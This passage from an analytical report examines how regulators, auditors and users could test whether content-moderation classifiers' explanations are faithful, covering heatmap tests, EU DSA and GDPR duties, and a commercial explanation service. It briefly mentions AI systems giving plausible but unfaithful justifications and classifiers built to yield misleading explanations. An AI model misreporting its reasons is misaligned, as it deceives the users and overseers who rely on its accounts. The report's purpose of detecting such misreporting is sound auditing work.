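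Averages can hide failures in small groups. In the Dyżurnet data, about 75% of the people marked with boxes were female and only 3% were boys, and one category had fewer than 50 images. If a classifier is right on 45 of 50 images, its accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The body should therefore publish the number of images in each group next to that group's result.

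Outsiders can't rerun such a test, so they have to trust the agency that ran it. A second agency could run the same program on its own collection, which would at least show whether the result depends on one set of images or labels.

### Comparing a heatmap with known regions

The server can also measure how much of a heatmap falls on the part of an image that is supposed to matter:

overlap = heat inside the region / total heat

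This score needs a baseline, because a map that is equally bright everywhere scores 0.60 if the region covers 60% of the image. A simpler version, the pointing game, counts how often the hottest point lies on the right object. *Grad-CAM* also gave credit when a heatmap was too faint to point to an object that wasn't there. With this rule, Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for an earlier method.

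Like overlap with human rationales, this measure gives a faithful heatmap a low score if the classifier relies on the wrong thing, such as the furniture. When the overlap is low, the program can delete the person and the background separately to test whether the classifier or the heatmap is at fault.

If experts haven't drawn boxes around the relevant regions, a detector has to find them, but detectors are least reliable on the images an auditor most needs them for. Gutfeter and colleagues trained a detector to find intimate body parts. Its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.61 on explicit images but only 0.24 on neutral ones. In low-quality photographs, it sometimes mistook armpits, lips or fingers for intimate body parts. If a classifier wrongly flagged such a photograph, the detector could make the same mistake, and their agreement would seem to confirm the flag.

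### Lawful substitutes

Researchers can also test explanations on material that anyone may hold. Hall, Sakzad and Minagar (2022), in *A proof of concept implementation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, did this for digital forensics, where examiners search seized devices for evidence. They made 23 virtual hard disks and trained models to make predictions about the images, videos and file-system metadata on them. They then explained the predictions with LIME and used the results to discuss what such tools might offer examiners.

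Manufactured disks would suit a test in which the reason for a classification is planted. For example, a team could give all the target files on some disks an unusual creation date and count how often LIME ranked that date as the most important feature.

Substitute images are better for testing an explanation method than for learning what a particular classifier relies on. When Gutfeter and colleagues trained their network only on public adult pornography and everyday photographs, its accuracy on the Dyżurnet images fell from 89.57% to 70.99%. Labelling every image explicit would have scored 64%. The researchers suggest that the collections define sexual content differently and that many of the public images are video frames that aren't clearly explicit on their own. A heatmap method that finds a planted symbol in lawful pictures may well find one in illegal pictures too, if the network has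 the same design. But a classifier that doesn't rely on the background in lawful pornography might still rely on it in the images it was built for.

### Does the background or skin tone matter?

Some shortcuts can be found by testing a classifier on harmless pictures. Gutfeter and colleagues ran an early version of their classifier on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and looked at the false alarms. Many showed people with food or other objects near their mouths, close-ups of hands, or rooms with a bed. The researchers blamed the small number of neutral images in the training data. After they added more images, including neutral ones, the error rate on COCO fell from 1.6% to 0.8%.

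A tester could check whether a bed affects the classifier's score by comparing flag rates for photographs with and without one, or by pasting the same person into different rooms. If the score rises whenever there is a bed, the classifier uses the background. She could then have a program repeat the comparison on the closed server by replacing everything outside the expert-drawn boxes.

Skin tone is harder to isolate, and a heatmap can't help, because it highlights the same person whether the classifier responds to colour or to shape. The tester can compare false alarms on lawful photographs of people with different skin tones, but the photographs may also differ in lighting, clothing and setting. To avoid those differences, she can recolour only the skin in one photograph. As a control, she should shift the colours of an equally large part of the background by the same amount. If only the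 change to the skin moves the score, the classifier is sensitive to skin tone.

Xu and colleagues ran a much cruder colour test on SafeVision, their guard model for images. A red filter over the whole picture lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 90.6%. The small drop is reassuring about colour in general, but it provides almost no evidence about skin tone in nudity decisions, because the filter changes everyone's skin at once and only 86 of the 2,454 test images were in the sexual category.

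### What separate detectors make checkable

A developer can also build the system so that parts of its explanation are easier to check. NASK's planned system splits the decision about illegal material into two parts: whether the image is sexually explicit and whether it shows a minor. Each part can be right or wrong on its own, so an error can be traced to one of them. Gutfeter and colleagues studied the first part and compared a network that classifies the whole image with one that classifies each person separately:

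| What the network classifies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 90.17% |
| Each person found by a detector | 89.27% |
| Each person in a box drawn by experts | 89.82% |

In the second and third versions, the image receives the most serious label given to anyone in it. If the system reports that the person on the left caused the flag, the report is true by construction, because the rule takes the image's label from that person's. The server can also check whether the box contains a person and whether the person's label matches the experts'. Neither the rule nor these checks show why the network gave the person that label.

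The small differences in accuracy suggest that the network can classify images accurately without most of the background. They don't show that it doesn't use the background when it receives the whole image, because the versions could be correct on different images. Comparing the two scores for each image would be more informative, and the server could do this without releasing any images.

Body parts alone couldn't justify the verdict, because they were visible in 9% of the neutral images and not visible in 12% of the images showing sexual activity. Gutfeter and colleagues therefore recommend adding the detectors to the system but not using them as its final classifier. This creates a new risk, because if the whole-image network makes the decision and a detector supplies the reason, that reason can correctly describe the image without explaining why the network made its decision.

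Later systems combine regions with language. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) enlarges parts of an image and has a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, check them for violations. If the model finds none, it describes the image at several levels, and a language model compares the descriptions with the platform's rules. A tester could delete one statement from a description and rerun this comparison without seeing the picture. However, she might have trouble getting a description, because some vision-language models refuse to process such images.

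### Separate claims or a written reason

Akyon and Temizel extend the idea of checkable parts by training a compact model to describe film frames as scene graphs, which list the people and objects in a frame and their locations, attributes and relations. A graph might show that a man in one box is holding a knife in another. The model also assigns tags such as "violence". The SenBen collection contains 13,999 frames from 157 films, so it is a lawful substitute for what users upload.

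A graph is useful because a program can mark each of its claims right or wrong. On 2,000 test frames, the model found 42% of the sensitive objects but only 24% of the relations, averaged over categories. Gemini 3 Pro found 73% of the relations, but it had an advantage because it had drafted the labels that a human reviewer then corrected. These figures measure how accurately the graph describes the image, not whether the graph produced the tag.

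In Akyon and Temizel's model, one part writes a scene graph and another assigns the tags. Both use the same visual features, but the tagging part doesn't receive the graph, although the paper says that with scene graphs "the output is the explanation". A graph could therefore correctly include a knife while the "violence" tag came from dim lighting. Separating the two parts raised the F1 score for tags from 0.516 to 0.594, so the more accurate design also has the weaker link between the explanation and the decision.

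A platform could restore the link by calculating the tag from the graph, with a rule such as "flag the frame if one person is hitting another". The graph would then be faithful to the final decision, but the system would miss violence whenever the model missed the relation, which would happen often at 24% recall. If the platform keeps the separate tags, it can paint out the knife and check whether the tag disappears along with the claim.

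SafeVision instead writes a reason of fewer than 30 words. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate such reasons from 0 to 10 for precision, conciseness and consistency with the image. SafeVision's reasons averaged 8.99 and GPT-4o's own averaged 8.04. Consistency again measures whether the reason is correct about the image, while precision and conciseness concern the writing. GPT-4o had no access to SafeVision's internal calculations, so it couldn't have judged faithfulness.

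In its standard format, SafeVision gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason cannot influence the verdict. Consistent with this, its accuracy across six collections of unsafe images averaged 89.1% both when it wrote reasons and when it gave only a label. For new categories, Xu and colleagues have the model describe the image and give its reason before its verdict. With that format, testers could cut or alter the reason and see whether the verdict changes.

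One of their examples comes closer to a test of faithfulness. They gave SafeVision a nude artwork under two policies, one that counted such art as adult content and one that didn't, and its verdict changed to match. This shows that the policy affected the decision for at least that picture. An authorised body could repeat the test on a closed server with thousands of images and publish only how often the verdicts changed. Rating the written reasons would be harder, because the body couldn't send the images to an outside service such as GPT-4o and would need a judge model that runs on its own machines.

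## Can someone outside the platform check its explanations?

An agency with its own server can alter thousands of images and record how the classifier responds to each one, but a user whose post is removed has only that one decision and whatever the platform tells her about it. European Union law sets a minimum for what the platform must tell her.

### What the platform must tell the user

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published, requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a hosting service removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account. This applies both to illegal content and to content that breaks the service's own terms. The statement has to cover:

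- what the service did and, where relevant, for how long and in which territory
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including whether it acted on a report
- any use of automated means to detect the post or take the decision
- the law or contract term that the post broke, and why
- how the user can contest the decision

A platform has to disclose that software took part, but not how the software reached its result. It doesn't have to give the classifier's score, the threshold or the words that raised the score.

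The "facts and circumstances" come closest to what this user would need. The article's examples of these concern how the case began, such as a report from another user. One could still argue that, if a classifier alone decided, the words behind its score are circumstances the platform relied on. Even then, the platform would only have to name the words, without giving any evidence that they produced the score.

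Article 15 does require platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year. These figures are about verdicts, though, and a classifier with few errors can still come with software that explains every verdict wrongly.

### The rule and the score

Suppose a platform removes "These idiots let Muslims pray here" and sends the user this notice: "Your post breaks our rule against attacks on people because of their religion. An automated system detected and removed it." Both sentences may well be correct, but they don't show whether the score of 0.90 came from "Muslims", "idiots" or the two words together.

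Now suppose the score came from the word "Muslims", and the same classifier also removes "Muslims open a bakery on Mill Street". The platform sends the same notice, but this post didn't break the rule, and the baker can say so in an appeal. The first user can't tell that the classifier relied on the group name in her case too, because the reason in her notice is acceptable.

A platform can satisfy Article 17 by showing which rule a post broke, without explaining why the classifier gave the post its score. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce rules in their own terms.

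### A right to the reasons that actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further, letting people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case where the explanation appeared to be false.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her showed very good credit standing. A court in Vienna asked whether she had to be able to determine if the decision "was actually based on the information provided", that is, if the explanation was faithful.

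An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the formula and the values it used for her, along with a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then check whether the stated rule fitted the other scores.

The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. But the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A test could show that such a statement is wrong, much as it could for a prediction about a counterfactual post.

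The ruling therefore requires the explanation to be true, but it doesn't give the customer a right to evidence that it is. The Court answered the question about checking together with two others, and mentioned only the explanation in its answer. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. An authority could also use its investigative powers to test the explanation, but the ruling doesn't require it to.

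This right covers decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is less clear which moderation decisions qualify. Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR Quo Vadis* reports that a 2025 draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidelines on the GDPR, accepted that automated removals and suspensions may qualify. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft's emphasis on the error rates of moderation tools, though these rates again concern the tools' verdicts rather than their explanations.

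The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines cover statements of reasons and complaints, among other duties. They also say that a recommender system's choice of content may count as an automated decision, notably when the consequences for someone are serious. By that standard, suspending an account that earns someone a living seems more likely to qualify than removing one joke. The guidelines interpret the two laws and can't add a duty to prove that the stated reason for a decision was the one that led to it.

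### Why one user cannot detect a false explanation

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the user to someone a bouncer turns away from a club. Suppose he says the problem is her white shoes. She is wearing white shoes, so the reason fits, but she doesn't know whether he would admit someone else in the same shoes.

There is a proof that a user with one decision and one explanation can't tell whether a service relied on a feature it conceals. The proof divides the features of each case into those the service may admit to using and those it wants to hide. For a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules that use only the admissible features would produce the result the user received, and a single case can't rule out any of them.

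The argument holds even if nobody is lying, because the user is in the same position when software highlights "idiots" by mistake and the score actually came from "Muslims". Deliberate deception is also possible, since researchers have built classifiers that yield misleading explanations.

#### Comparing cases

Several users can do better. If the woman in white shoes sees the bouncer admit someone else in white shoes, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair, meaning that the admissible features are the same but the decisions differ:

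admissible features of case 1 = admissible features of case 2, but decision 1 ≠ decision 2

They proved that at least one such pair exists whenever a classifier's decisions depend on a concealed feature, and that none exists otherwise, but finding one can take a long time. They trained 30 small neural networks on a public collection of 1,000 credit profiles and treated four features as concealed: employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner. For each of 50 profiles, they replaced the four concealed values with those of each of the other 49. The decision changed in only 4.25% of these comparisons on average.

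If each comparison has an independent chance p of revealing a contradiction, the chance of finding none in n comparisons is

chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0425, a tester needs 107 comparisons to reduce this chance below 1%. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160. They don't explain the difference, but this p is an average, and p varied a great deal between networks, so a cautious tester should plan for more than 107. When they changed only sex and marital status, the verdict changed in 0.27% of comparisons, so a tester would need well over a thousand. Finding no contradiction also doesn't prove that the explanation is true.

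Suppose a platform removes "These idiots let Muslims pray here" and tells the user that the word "idiots" was the only reason, but leaves up another user's post, "These idiots let nurses pray here". The pair refutes that explanation, because if "idiots" had been enough for removal, the second post would have been removed too. Vaguer explanations are harder to contradict. The same pair wouldn't refute a notice that cites the rule against religious attacks, since nurses aren't a religious group, or a heatmap that shows "idiots" as one of several words that contributed.

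Two posts this similar seldom occur by chance, so the users would have to write them. They would also have to repeat the comparison, because the platform might have updated its classifier between the two posts or never scanned the second one. Testing on a live platform could also get them suspended, because the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and some of the most informative test posts might contain such content. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a service can limit the number of queries or block the people who send them.

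### What each kind of access allows

An outsider's options depend mostly on whether she can run the classifier herself. The table shows which tests each kind of access allows.

| What the outsider has | What she can check | What she still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| One notice | Whether the stated reason fits the post and the rule | Whether that reason produced the score |
| The transparency database | Patterns in the stated grounds and the use of automation | Anything that requires the post or the classifier |
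| Repeated queries that return verdicts | Counterfactual posts and contradictions between cases | Changes too small to alter the verdict |
| Repeated queries that return scores | Deletion tests, and her own LIME or SHAP explanations | What happens inside the network |
| The model's weights | Gradients, randomised weights and interventions inside the network | Planted words, unless she can also retrain the classifier in the same way |

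The second row refers to the Commission's public database. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it tracks platforms' moderation decisions almost in real time and contains the information that platforms must give to users. Because Article 17 requires neither the post nor the classifier's score, a researcher can't use these entries to rerun a decision. She might find that a platform sends the same sentence with every hate-speech removal, which would make the explanations uninformative, though not necessarily false.

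Even patterns in the stated grounds warrant some caution. At the workshop on 2 December 2026, the Commission, platforms and national regulators discussed the quality of the data, the labels for different violations, and inconsistencies between the database and the platforms' own transparency reports.

Being able to query the classifier repeatedly makes the biggest difference to what an outsider can check. If she can change a post and see the new score, she can run most of the behavioural tests a developer would use, provided she is querying the classifier that made the original decision. A public version with an older model or a different threshold may behave differently, so the platform should record which version produced each decision and keep that version available for testing.

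### An explanation service on the market

Hive, which sells moderation software, offers written explanations as a separate product. A customer submits a text of up to 1,024 characters, a class (sexual, bullying, hate or violence) and the severity score, from 0 to 3, that Hive's moderation model gave the text. The service returns a written reason for that score. The example in Hive's *Text Moderation Explanations* is "You are the worst person I have ever met", with a severity of 2 for bullying.

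Hive's documentation describes the product as explaining why a text received its score. It lists the supported languages and the request format, but it reports no test of whether the reasons match the moderation model's calculation. It doesn't mention deletion tests, tests with altered texts, or even ratings by people. Hive may have run such tests without publishing them, but a customer can't tell from this page whether the explanations are faithful.

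The three inputs are also a reason for doubt, because they contain the verdict but nothing about how the model reached it. If the service has no other connection to the moderation model, it can only write a plausible justification for an existing score, as GPT-3 did when researchers told it which verdict to defend. The documentation doesn't say whether it has one.

A customer could test the service's explanations by sending it false scores. Suppose she submits "The library opens at nine" as hate with a severity of 3. If the service explains why the sentence is severely hateful, it has justified a score that the moderation model almost certainly never gave. She could also send one borderline post twice, with severities of 1 and 3, and compare the reasons. If the service justifies any score she sends, its explanations follow from what she enters. It would be more reassuring if the service flagged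 a false score, but that would show only that it checks whether scores are reasonable.

Deleting the words that a reason cites would be a coarse test, because the moderation model has only four severity levels. A deletion that nearly moves a post from level 2 to level 1 looks the same as one that has no effect, so she would need to test many posts, or use a finer score if Hive provides one.

### Appeals test the decision

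Platforms handle complaints about their own moderation, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the outcome. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions since the system began, and platforms have reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). Users chose which decisions to appeal, so 30% isn't the error rate for moderation in general.

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a higher rate from platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, when they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39.1%. Most of the complaints involved TikTok, Meta and Google. The count includes partial reversals, so the difference from 30% doesn't necessarily mean that moderation got worse.

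A reversal is evidence that the decision was wrong, but the explanation may still have been right. Suppose the notice to the baker had read, "The classifier flagged this post because it contains the word 'Muslims'." A reviewer would restore the post because naming a religious group breaks no rule, even though the explanation was faithful. A reviewer may also uphold the removal of the post about idiots even if the software wrongly attributed the score to "idiots".

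Reversals could still provide a clue if platforms recorded each post's highlights alongside the outcome of its appeal. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers reversed 60% of the appealed removals in which "Muslims" had the strongest highlight, but only 20% of the others. A developer would then have good reason to test whether the classifier was using the word as a shortcut. She would still have to change the posts and rerun the classifier, because posts with that highlight might be harder to judge.

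#### Outside dispute bodies

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though its rulings don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases, according to the Commission.

The number of cases has since grown. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, writes that Appeals Centre Europe, which he heads, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. Its reviewers compare the content with the platform's policies. They disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases where posts reported as hate speech had been left up. This is useful evidence about how platforms apply their rules, but the centre doesn't need to run a classifier to produce it.

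Reviewers often lack even the content. Two-thirds of the centre's eligible disputes from individual users concerned suspended accounts, but the centre received the relevant material and could decide based on it in fewer than 150 of them. Courthouse News reports that YouTube supplied no original content during the period covered, so reviewers had to use links from the users. YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. Without the post, an outside body can't compare the classifier's scores for two versions of it.

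### What auditors and researchers could ask for

Article 37 of the DSA gives auditors much better access. The largest platforms have to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, open their premises and all relevant data to the auditors, and answer their questions. The audit covers the platform's duties under the DSA, including the duty to provide statements of reasons.

But auditors check compliance with those duties, and Article 17 doesn't require a platform to validate its explanations. An auditor could sample 1,000 notices, confirm that each contains the required items and give a positive opinion without running the classifier. The auditor would have to add a separate test to find out whether the reasons were faithful.

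The audits published so far in 2026 have focused on subjects other than moderation explanations. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe reports about child safety, generative AI and fraud, but mention no audit that tested whether a moderation explanation matched a classifier. Auditors do sometimes contradict the companies that pay them, as when FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its site.

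Many auditors also declined to judge subjects that regulators were already investigating. KPMG did not assess TikTok's measures on transparency obligations, the protection of minors or the tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left out seven risks at the shopping site Shein, which partly concerned how the site explained its recommender systems. Auditors said regulators had more detailed information than they did. Deferring to regulators may be a sensible way to avoid conflicting findings, but it leaves the public without an independent assessment until the investigations end.

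Regulators can ask more direct questions. Under Article 40, the Commission or the responsible national regulator can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. A regulator could therefore ask which deletion tests the platform ran, what random baseline it used and how the results differed for posts that name a religion. It would also be useful to learn that the platform had run no such tests.

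Independent researchers can get non-public data through a national regulator if they are studying systemic risks, which include risks to fundamental rights. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within 15 days. The Commission says researchers and civil society now have unprecedented access to information about moderation. Its February 2026 announcement gives no example of a study that used this access to test explanations.

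A researcher could make such an objection less persuasive by asking for results instead of the model. She would supply 1,000 pairs of posts, with the posts in each pair differing by one word, and the platform would run them through the deployed classifier and return the scores and explanations. It wouldn't have to release any weights or users' posts. Article 40 uses the phrase "access to data", so a platform might reply that it has no duty to create new data by running an experiment. But the article also lists application programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another, as a way to provide access. An interface to the classifier would let the researcher run the pairs herself.
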